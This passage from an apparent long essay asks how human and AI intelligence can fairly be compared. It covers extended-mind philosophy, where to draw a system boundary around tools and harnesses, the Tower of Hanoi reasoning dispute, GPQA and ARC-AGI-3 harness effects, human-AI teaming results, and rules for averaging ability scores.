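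A test can support such predictions without measuring the same trait in people and machines. The age of a car helps to predict breakdowns and the age of a person helps to predict illness, even though engine wear and ageing are different processes. Someone who only wants to choose between two LLMs can therefore use a test without settling whether it is invariant. Sühr and colleagues largely accept this use of benchmarks and cite evidence that model rankings often stay the same on a new version of a test even when scores change. But they add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. A person and an LLM have learned from very different material, so their ranking could easily change from one test to the next.

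### What would show that a test transfers

To use a human IQ test to compare people with machines, researchers would need evidence from both groups. They would first have to specify what the test is meant to measure and which machines they want to compare, then collect scores from a reasonable number of models that are not just variants of one another. People and models would answer the same new questions under conditions as similar as possible. If the loadings and intercepts were about the same in both groups, so that the questions correlated in the same way and were hard in the same order, this would be good evidence of measurement invariance.

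There may be too few independent models for a precise estimate. It is more practical to check whether the score predicts the same things in models as in people. Suppose people who score 110 on a test later solve an average of 60 of 100 new planning problems, and people who score 130 solve an average of 70. Researchers could publish these figures and then give the planning problems to models with the same scores.

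| IQ score | People | Models, if the test transfers | Models, if the score is too high | Models, if the score is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 60 | about 60 | 30 | 40 |
| 130 | 70 | about 70 | 40 | 40 |

If the score is too high, the test still ranks the models correctly, but a model that scores 130 plans much worse than a person with that score. If the score is irrelevant, it doesn't help to choose between models either. The tasks should cover more than one kind of problem, since an IQ score is useful for people because it predicts so many things. They should also test abilities that people with high scores can be assumed to have, such as storing new memories, for which GPT-5 got no points on the AGI Score.

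Researchers can also run an experiment on models that would be difficult with people. They can train one copy of a model on thousands of pattern puzzles, leave another copy unchanged, and give both the planning problems. If the first copy gains 30 IQ points but plans no better than the second, the extra points do not reflect a general improvement in reasoning.

None of the IQ results described above comes with this kind of evidence, so a model's score of 130 does not yet support the conclusions we would draw from a person's. Some tests may transfer to machines better than others. The scales problems are a plausible candidate, since a model has to work out an answer that is not on the page. Digit span in its usual form is a poor candidate, because a model can read off the answer and even Gemini Nano gets the top mark.

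## Whether a calculator or search engine counts as part of the system

Suppose a woman multiplies 4,817 by 396 on a calculator and writes down 1,907,532. She and the calculator solved the problem together, though she only pressed keys and copied out the answer. Before we can say how good the solver is at arithmetic, we need a system boundary, which is a line between what we are testing and what counts as outside help.

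Brain-based definitions exclude a calculator because it is not part of anyone's nervous system. Test-based definitions usually rely on the rules of the test, which specify what a test-taker may use. A problem-solving definition covers whatever does the solving, so someone has to decide whether that includes the calculator or search engine.

Legg and Hutter's formula has the same gap, because it works wherever we draw the line between the agent and the environment. If the calculator is part of the environment, pressing its keys is one of the woman's actions, and the calculator helps her only in environments that contain one. If it is part of the agent, she has it in every environment, and her score can be higher.

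### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that a mind can extend beyond the skull. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. They cite estimates by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 with a button, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so they are using the screen to help them think.

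A player might instead have a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would probably count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers ask why the button should be treated differently when the only obvious difference is that it is outside the head. The underlying rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that we should count a process as cognitive wherever it happens if we would count it as cognitive in the head.

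Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns memory. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, and Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook. If he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there instead, even if his brain had been exactly the same.

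They identify four features of Otto's case:

- He relies on the notebook constantly and rarely acts without it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They are less sure about the last feature, because people may acquire some beliefs without noticing.

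One objection is that a person's real mind consists of the abilities they can take anywhere, and Otto could lose his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga could also lose her memory, for instance by drinking too much, and that some people always carry their tools. The philosopher Brie Gertler notes that their argument implies a calculator may be part of someone's cognitive processing if they keep it clipped to them and use it consistently. She finds the further claim about Otto's beliefs more contentious, but we need only the claim about processing to compare problem-solvers.

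Clark and Chalmers recommend this wider use of "belief" because it explains more, without claiming that people ordinarily use the word this way, so their proposal is close to an explication in Carnap's sense. But the requirement of automatic acceptance has an odd result if we use it to set a boundary for testing. Someone who checks everything they read in a reference book would have a weaker claim to count the book as part of their mind than someone who believes all of it.

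### The pencil that didn't think

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, the philosophers Adams and Aizawa put their objection as a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because "it was coupled to the mathematician".

Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of the "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are closely connected. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are connected to the muscle but are not part of it. In the same way, Otto's reliance on his notebook does not by itself make the notebook part of his memory.

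Adams and Aizawa think the answer depends on the kind of process involved. They propose that cognition requires "non-derived content", meaning it must include states whose meaning does not come from social convention. The words "53rd Street" in Otto's notebook mean something only because English speakers agree on what they mean, but they think his thought about the street does not depend on such an agreement. They add that brains seem to process information on different principles from DVD players or digital cameras, but admit that psychologists have no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they had also accepted that cognition could extend beyond the brain, but said that nobody had shown that it does so now.

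The joke is a little unfair, because no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either. Clark and Chalmers need only claim that the mathematician and the pencil form a system that does arithmetic. In his reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), Clark argues that his critics' account casts doubt on extended minds only if they add implausible claims to it. Lassiter and Kagan (2013), in *The coupling-constitution fallacy*, also argue that the charge fails.

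Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, agree that the main argument for extended minds does not commit the fallacy, but they think the charge raises a good question about when cognition spreads across a connected system. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for its "semantic activity", roughly what it does with meanings. Someone who notices that a calculator's answer is ten times too large and redoes the sum seems closer to meeting this condition than someone who copies down whatever appears. If so, checking an aid is a reason to include it in the system, even though repeated checking counts against inclusion under Clark and Chalmers's requirement of automatic acceptance.

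We can compare problem-solvers without settling whether a notebook is ever part of a mind. A tester can score a woman alone or together with her calculator, as long as the tester reports which was scored. But Adams and Aizawa's warning still applies: a high score for the pair does not show that either part is intelligent.

### The man in the robot

Chen uses a thought experiment to argue that problem-solving ability is a poor definition of intelligence. A man sits in a robot that gives him superhuman strength, great speed and extreme precision. He can now solve many problems he couldn't solve without it, such as getting a car out of a ditch. But Chen thinks the robot leaves him about as intelligent as before, because he is still in control.

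Limiting intelligence to what a solver achieves by processing information excludes the robot's strength. It excludes precision less clearly, because a robot that can thread a needle probably uses cameras and a computer to guide its hand. Chen's own definition seems to need a similar restriction. It includes the ability to benefit from predictions, and a man who predicts that a rock will fall on him benefits more if he can move fast enough to avoid it.

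If we add a chess computer to the robot, the man and the robot can together beat a grandmaster, though the man is still no better at chess. This time the robot's contribution is clearly the kind of ability we test when we test intelligence. This suggests that the problem-solving definition is compatible with Chen's example, as long as we distinguish the intelligence of a part from the capability of the whole. The man with the robot has a different level of problem-solving ability from the man alone.

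We can't always separate a person's ability from a tool's by subtracting scores. Suppose a woman solves 60 of 100 word problems alone and 90 with a calculator. The calculator solves none alone, because it can't read the questions. The 30 extra problems required both the woman and the calculator, so it would be wrong to say that the calculator has half her ability. To compare people, we can give them the same calculator. If a man solves 70 with it, the woman is 20 problems better at solving word problems with a calculator.

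### Three kinds of aid

Aids differ in how much of the problem they leave to the user. Suppose the woman wants to know what it will cost to tile a floor of 4.2 by 3.5 metres.

A calculator performs a fixed operation, so the user has to know which calculation to do. Someone working out the cost of tiles has to know to multiply the length and width of the area, add something for broken tiles, and multiply the result by the price per square metre. If she adds the length and width instead, the calculator will add them correctly, but the cost will be wrong.

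A search engine supplies other people's knowledge. She might find a price of £30 per square metre and advice to buy 10% more tiles than the floor needs. She still has to choose what to search for, decide which page to trust, and work out that 14.7 square metres plus 10%, at £30 each, comes to £485.10.

A builder or an LLM may do all the thinking, while she only describes the room, receives the answer £485.10 and repeats it to her husband. Block's man who passes moves between two chess grandmasters is an extreme case. But if she asks an LLM only to check her arithmetic, it does little more than a calculator would. The deciding factor is the part of the problem she hands over, and a record of her requests would be better evidence of that than the name of the tool.

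Clark and Chalmers allow that another person could be part of someone's mind, given enough trust, reliance and access. They suggest that a waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about their favourite meals, and an accountant might store other beliefs. This may be a reasonable way to explain the customer's behaviour, but it would be a strange way to test their ability, because someone who knows nothing about tax would count as good at it after hiring an accountant.

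In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Clark and Chalmers thought that for most people the internet would probably fail several of their conditions for counting as part of the mind. Smartphones have made access much easier, but a search still tends to fail the condition that the person has already accepted the information in the past. The searcher has usually never seen the page before, so finding it is more like learning something than remembering it.

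### Paper, writing and schooling

If outside help doesn't count, it is unclear how much to take away from a person. Most adults would struggle to multiply 4,817 by 396 without paper. With paper, they can write down the result of each step and only have to do small steps such as 6 × 7 in their heads. An examiner can take away the paper, but not the method they learned at school.

This suggests a practical rule that counts schooling as part of the person, because it has already changed what they can do, and paper as an aid, because they need it during the test. By the same rule, an LLM's training is part of the model, but a database it searches during the test is an aid. If intelligence is defined as learning efficiency, schooling and training still matter, but they count as prior knowledge rather than help.

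The rule does not treat the two sides equally. A closed-book test takes away the woman's library, but an LLM has already absorbed much of its contents during training. The woman may also have learned to think with her tools. Clark and Chalmers point out that children learn with language and physical aids around them, so their brains develop to complement those aids. Someone who always did long multiplication on paper had little reason to learn a method that works without it.

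Pothos and Widdows attribute much of human achievement to a "community of knowledge", in which each person depends on discoveries by people they have never met, and which written language allows to span the world. A physicist without books or colleagues would have the same brain but would probably discover much less. Anyone comparing an LLM with "human intelligence" therefore needs to say whether they mean one person or a civilisation with libraries. Pothos and Widdows also note that the educational settings that adopted early intelligence testing emphasised written answers, which suits an LLM because its training consists mostly of text.

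### The software around a model

An LLM needs other software to write text. Given some text, the model calculates how likely each possible next piece is. The other software chooses a piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Without this loop the model could not finish a sentence, so any sensible boundary around the system has to include the loop.

The written reasoning that many models produce before they answer is harder to classify. It resembles notes on paper, because it stores intermediate results outside the model's parameters. It also resembles a person's inner speech, because the model writes it without help and uses it to get from one step to the next. A tester who forbids it should probably ask what the equivalent restriction on a person would be, since nobody can stop a person from thinking before they answer.

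The other additions belong to the harness, the software that feeds a model its task, manages its memory and carries out its actions.

- A memory store saves notes and shows them to the model in a later session. If the model wrote the notes, always receives them and acts on them, the arrangement is quite similar to Otto's notebook. If an engineer wrote them, they could contain part of the solution.
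- Code execution lets a model write a program and have a computer run it. For simple sums it serves as a calculator. For a harder task, such as planning a timetable, the model may have devised the method itself or used a ready-made program that other people wrote.
- The parts of the harness that click buttons and move files are more like Chen's robot, since they carry out decisions the model has already made. But a harness can also include hints about a particular type of puzzle, and then its designer has done some of the solving.

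The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score, as GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. Reporting a model's score without describing the harness leaves out part of the system.

### Tools in the CHC-based definition of AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues draw a fairly narrow boundary around the system when they apply CHC theory to AI. They disable external tools for the tests of common sense, arithmetic and written working memory. They also exclude the quality of a system's "actuators", the parts that move things, so Chen's man should gain almost nothing from his robot. A fast and steady robot hand would still help on the test of drawing circles with a mouse.

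They are particularly worried about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness and so appears more general than it is.

A very long context window, which lets a model take in a lot of text at once, can be used in place of long-term memory. For example, a developer can give the model a project's entire code every time, so it doesn't have to remember any of it. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. If a model can take in 750,000 words and a project produces 50,000 words a day, the window is full after 15 days, and someone has to decide what to leave out.

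The other is using search in place of reliable recall. A model that invents facts may stop doing so when it can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no memory of its own experiences that it can keep updating. Searching public web pages can't replace that memory, because they won't include things like what a client said last Tuesday.

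These warnings are useful because they help predict when a system will fail. But Otto also uses a strength, his ability to read, to make up for a weakness. Anyone who accepts the parity principle will ask why an AI system's notes should not count as memory if they work as well as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's parameters. If notes worked equally well for months, the only obvious reason to count the module but not the notes would be that the module is inside the model. Their stronger objection, which researchers can test, is that the current workarounds do not work as well.

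They also make an exception for current affairs, such as who is president of the United States, by enabling search. This is sensible because a model otherwise could not know about events after its training ended. But that part of the score, worth 1 point out of 100, measures the model with a search engine, while the arithmetic score measures it without a calculator, so the total does not describe a system with one fixed boundary.

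### Three rules for a fair comparison

When we compare people with machines, we can set the boundaries of the systems in at least three reasonable ways. Both sides can work without tools, both can have the same tools, or each can have its usual tools. The invented scores below show how many of 100 tasks from an accountant's office three solvers each complete.

| Rule | Woman | Model A | Model B | Order |
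|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 40 | 55 | 50 | A, B, woman |
| Same calculator and search engine | 75 | 65 | 70 | Woman, B, A |
| Usual tools | 85 | 90 | 70 | A, woman, B |

Without tools, the models do better than the woman because they remember more tax rules and can do longer sums. When everyone gets a calculator and a search engine, the woman gains 35 points because she knows what to look up and notices when an answer makes no sense, while Model A gains 10. When each uses their usual tools, the woman adds her spreadsheets and old files, and Model A adds code execution, a memory store and a harness designed for accounts. Model B normally has only a calculator and a search engine, so its score is the same as in the previous comparison.

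Banning tools tests what each solver can do with its own resources. This rule is the closest to an ordinary IQ test, and it suits a psychologist studying reasoning or an employer who wants to know what happens when the internet connection fails. Its weakness is that "no tools" needs a definition, since the woman keeps her language and schooling, and the model has to keep the loop that lets it write.

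Giving a person and an LLM the same tools shows which makes better use of them, because a difference in scores can't come from one having a better calculator. It can still come from the design of the tools, since a spreadsheet with small buttons suits a person and one that takes typed commands suits an LLM. A fair test would give each a version it can operate easily, with the same functions.

The comparison that allows usual tools may be the most useful of the three for a company, because it shows who would do the work better in practice, but it is the weakest measure of the intelligence of the woman or the model alone. If Model A's developer improves the harness and the score rises from 90 to 95, the system has become more capable even though the model's parameters have not changed.

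None of these rules justifies comparing the woman's score of 40 without tools to Model A's score of 90 with its usual tools. That comparison gives a gap of 50 points, but the gap is 15 when neither uses tools and 5 when both use their usual tools.

The last rule becomes harder to apply once the woman's usual tools include Model A. If they complete 93 tasks together and Model A completes 90 without her, the company learns that she adds 3, but not whether she is more intelligent than Model A, because both results include Model A's work.

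## How tools change measured comparisons between people and AI

The accountant's scores were invented, but researchers have found similar effects with real people and models. The most useful studies change only the aid, so a change in the score most likely comes from the aid.

### Listing the moves or writing a program

The best-known dispute is about the Tower of Hanoi. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested LLMs without tools on four kinds of puzzle, making each harder by adding pieces, such as discs. They concentrated on reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, and took 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. The model had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

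Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five discs, which takes 31 moves. The reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested began to fail at seven or eight discs, and with a few more they almost never succeeded. They did no better when the prompt included the method for solving the puzzle. This surprised Shojaee and colleagues, because following a method should be easier than finding one.

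In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the models had the solution but could not or did not write it all out. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, and they took fewer than 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics.

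A limit on length can't explain most of the failures, though. Lawsen estimates that the models had room to list the moves for about 12 discs. He suggests that they cut their answers short anyway, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long", but stopping early would only have left a correct list with the end missing. Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves long before the end, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight discs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the test and no answer ran out of space, so length was not the main limit there either.

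In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) shortened the answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. In ten trials at each size, the model still struggled with about eight discs or more. When two models took turns, they struggled with four or more, mostly because they moved discs back and forth without making progress.

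Small errors may explain more of the fall in scores on longer puzzles. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of listing every move correctly is p raised to the power of the number of moves. With p at 99%, that chance is 73% for five discs, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. The score collapses even though the model is equally good at single moves throughout. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation on a ten-disc puzzle with randomly labelled discs, so that a model could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy fell with the number of moves roughly as it would if small errors accumulated.

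In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and found that performance dropped abruptly. They argue that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop suggests that the models rely on matching patterns. But they also give the formula above for the Tower of Hanoi, which produces an abrupt drop for any solver that occasionally slips, so the abruptness is weak evidence about how the models reason. A fixed rate of slips probably doesn't fully explain the drops either, since Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 discs than with 10.

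If slips are the problem, checking each move should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that requests each move separately, collects several answers, and accepts an answer when it leads by enough votes. The system solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

These versions of the puzzle test different abilities:

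| What the model has to produce | What this mainly tests |
|---|---|
| Every move, in one answer | Finding the method and following it for a long time without a slip |
| Every move, with the method supplied | Following a method without a slip |
| The next few moves from the current position | Choosing moves without having to track the position for long |
| A program that prints the moves | Knowing the method and writing it as code |
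| One move per request, chosen by a vote | The reliability of the whole system, including the software that runs the vote |

Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a maths exam. A teacher who asks students to integrate by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. The researchers add that programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so writing one proves little. This is a fair point about the Tower of Hanoi, a common exercise for beginning programmers. But neither result refutes the other, because a model can know the method and still be unable to carry out 255 moves reliably.

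The same is true of many people. At five seconds a move, a person would need about 85 minutes to write out the 1,023 moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, and most people would probably make a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues did not test people, so their study doesn't show that people are better at this task.

### The same tool for different users

River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, allows a cleaner comparison of models with and without code. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and an actor may be with another actor's agent only if their own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving it. They later dropped those cases and replied that most models had already failed with three pairs.

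Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini the solvable puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three. Without tools it failed, and for some solvable versions it answered that no solution existed. When it could write and run Python programs, it solved the five-pair puzzle, typically by having the computer search through the possible crossings. Access to tools changes what the puzzle tests, from whether a model can search and keep track of everyone in text to whether it can turn the puzzle into a search that a computer can do.

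Khan and colleagues then made the puzzle too large for a simple search, with 20 pairs and a boat for four. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, used Python to carry out a faulty plan and gave an invalid answer. o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it ran a simulation, found the fault and switched to a plan that worked. This case study covers a few conversations, so it only illustrates how two models can use the same tool differently.

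Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, found a similar pattern more systematically. They gave reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts Python or a scratchpad for notes. With suitable tools, the reasoning models did better than the ordinary ones at every level of difficulty, although neither kind could solve some of the puzzles.

Other aids help weaker solvers more. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compared direct answers with answers that a model could check and correct as it worked. On the same 84 puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning solved 24 (28.6%) directly and 28 (33.3%) with checking. Models without strong reasoning gained as much as 30 percentage points. Giving everyone the same aid can therefore widen or narrow the gap between two solvers, depending on the aid.

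### People with a search engine

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues tested how far web access can make up for missing expertise. Their benchmark, GPQA, consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in a question's subject got 65% right. The non-experts, who had or were working towards doctorates in other fields, got only 34% right, even though they spent more than half an hour on each question on average and could use anything on the web except AI assistants.

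Each question has four options, so someone who guessed would get about 25%. With their general education and access to the whole web, the non-experts scored only about nine points higher. Rein and colleagues did not test them without the web, so we can't tell how much of this gain came from searching. But the experiment is good evidence that people can have access to a field's knowledge without being able to use it. They may not know which terms to search for, or may find the right page and misunderstand it.

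The best system based on GPT-4 got 39% at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* now gives scores of 96.0% for Astra and 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the questions. The models are clearly far ahead of the non-experts, but subtracting 65 from 96 would overstate their lead over the experts. Rein and colleagues chose the Diamond questions partly because experts had answered them correctly and most non-experts had not, so the experts would score above 65% on that selection. In its table, OpenAI doesn't say whether the models could use tools on GPQA Diamond, although it does for some other tests.

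Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of expert-level questions from many academic subjects. OpenAI reports only scores with tools: 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On GPQA Diamond, Astra leads 96.0% to 93.7%. Fable 5.1 may have scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam because it has more knowledge of the subjects or because it is better at looking things up. To separate these explanations, we would need scores for both models on the same questions without tools.

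Even then, the difference between a model's two scores could reflect copying as well as skill at research, because a search may find a page that reproduces an exam question with its answer. Testers would have to block such pages or check the record of what the model read.

### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

A harness can matter even more than a search engine. ARC Prize published two sets of results on the same day for Astra playing the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, each using a different harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it replaces earlier material with a shorter version (compaction) when the conversation gets long.

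The two scores that people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different reasoning settings. Astra got the first at the maximum setting and the second at the high setting, one of several below it. Comparing the harnesses at the same setting gives these results:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
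| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no extended reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard one. At the high setting, the full test also cost less in the Provider Adapter harness ($18,817) than in the Standard one ($40,705).

OpenAI had described the likely reason in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also removed the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of removing old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates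 that the average human tester scored 48% on these games, so the two settings reduced the gap between Sol and that tester from about 35 points to about 10.

ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness is used to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under them. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

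OpenAI relies on the higher score, 99.9%, when it says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. It explains in a footnote that it changed two settings to match real use more closely, and that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. This is a reasonable defence of the score, but OpenAI's results table puts it next to 7.8% for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and that TNW had itself published the comparison without saying so. In the Standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is still a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8%.

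The Provider Adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people in one respect, because the human players could remember their plans from one move to the next. But they had no scratchpad, while both harnesses let Astra refer back to written text.

ARC Prize also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes and others to model combat and the guards' patrols. ARC Prize says these results reflect the model and its tools together, because the people had no such tools. A person who could write a route-finding program might also have needed fewer moves.

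### People who work with AI

If an AI system is better than a person at some task, the person using the system does worse, on average, than the system alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

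The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that updates itself, now covers many more experiments. It measures differences in standard deviations, as follows:

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If results follow a normal distribution, a difference of 0.53 means that an average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. That figure comes from 1,955 results, while the −0.35 comes from only 171, because most experiments did not test the AI system alone. The 95% confidence interval for the −0.35 runs from −0.52 to −0.18, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The pattern has lasted even though the 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI.

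Suppose an AI system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a person answers 70. The person accepts the system's answer on 80 questions and uses their own on the other 20, but can't tell when the system is wrong. We would expect the two together to get 0.9 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 86 right, which is 16 more than the person alone and 4 fewer than the system alone. If the person overruled the system only on the 10 questions it got wrong, and was right on 7 of them, the two together would get 97.

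A person given an AI system gains part of its ability, and how much depends on whether they know when to rely on it. This is a separate skill, which someone who does well without AI may lack. Results vary greatly between experiments, so some combinations of a person and an AI system probably do perform better than either alone.

We should not extend this finding to every tool. An experiment can compare a person with an AI system only if the system can do the task alone. A calculator can't solve word problems alone, but it can help someone solve more of them, as in the earlier example.

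### What a fair report has to state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what AI developers should report when they test a model's knowledge of chemistry and biology. If they compare the model with people, they should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. They should describe the testing conditions, such as which resources people could use, and any differences from the model's test. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of reference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models from spring 2025 against the standard and found noticeable differences.

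Most of these rules would work for any comparison between people and AI. The cases above suggest some details to report for both sides:

- Tools. For people, this includes paper, the web and AI assistants. For a model, it includes search, code and the harness, with a note of what the harness keeps or deletes between requests.
- Time. GPQA's non-experts took over half an hour per question, and a score from a five-minute limit would mean something else. A model's speed depends on its hardware, so the number of tokens is worth reporting too.
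- Money. This covers what the people earned, including any bonus for correct answers, and what it cost to run the model. ARC Prize's fixed fee, for example, was $115 per session.
- Attempts. People had one attempt at each ARC-AGI-3 environment. The scores in OpenAI's launch table are the best at any reasoning setting, which gives a model several chances to do well.

The number of attempts allowed can change a score a lot. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol had had an independent 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four, so it must have kept failing on many of the same tasks. Comparing Astra's score over four attempts with a person's score on one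 would exaggerate Astra's lead, but we can't tell by how much unless people also get more attempts.

In ARC Prize's tests, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, but it did so at its maximum reasoning setting. The harness preserved Astra's reasoning but didn't let it run code, and the people had no tools. Running Astra this way on the semi-private test cost about $315 per environment, roughly 25 times what a person was paid per attempt before bonuses.

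## Whether many abilities can be put on one scale

Suppose a woman and an AI system try the same 20 tasks with the same tools, time and number of attempts. To say which is more intelligent overall, we have to combine each one's results into a single number. For people, such a number is fairly informative because those who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others.

AI systems' abilities are much less even than people's. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that an LLM may solve very difficult college mathematics yet struggle with some basic arithmetic. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written when GPT-5.4 was current, Todd considers the leading models expert at coding tasks that take several hours but worse than almost everyone at organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

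LLMs can have jagged abilities even though researchers have found a general factor among them, because a factor can't reflect a weakness that all the models share. The ADeLe Team, a group that includes Zhou and Hernández-Orallo, however, calls it inconsistent to hold both that LLMs have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their abilities are jagged.

### Breadth and depth

Todd describes AI systems along two dimensions: how many tasks they can do, and how well they do each one. Deep Blue was narrow and strong, while GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was perhaps general and weak. The invented scores below, out of 100, compare a chess program with a person.

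| | Chess | Cooking | Reading a map | Writing a letter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Woman | 30 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 60 |

The woman has the higher average, but the program has the best single result. Counting the tasks each can do doesn't show which is more able either, because the count depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 50, the woman passes three tasks and the program passes one, but with a pass mark of 90, she passes none and the program still passes one.

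Any single scale therefore needs a rule for trading breadth against depth. Legg and Hutter's rule gives simpler environments more weight. Most people would call the woman more intelligent, which suggests that the everyday concept favours breadth, but we can't infer from this how much depth an extra task is worth.

### How the averaging rule decides the result

GPT-5's scores in the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues took from CHC theory are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 out of 10. Their arithmetic mean is 57%. Averaging the scores this way lets a strength make up for a weakness, because a point gained in mathematics counts as much as a point gained in memory.

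The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, so its geometric mean is zero whatever it scores in the other nine domains.

In October 2025, Fares Fourati proposed a compromise in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. He starts from a family of averages:

average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The scores are s₁ to sₙ, and p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula is the arithmetic mean. With p = ½, we average the square roots of the scores and square the result, which gives GPT-5 49%. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and negative values of p penalize low scores even more. Fourati averages the formula's results over every p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

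Fourati used a slightly older set of scores for GPT-5, which added up to 58%. With the final scores, his measure gives about 23%. The table shows the results of applying three rules to GPT-5 and to some invented systems.

| Scores in the ten domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence-based measure |
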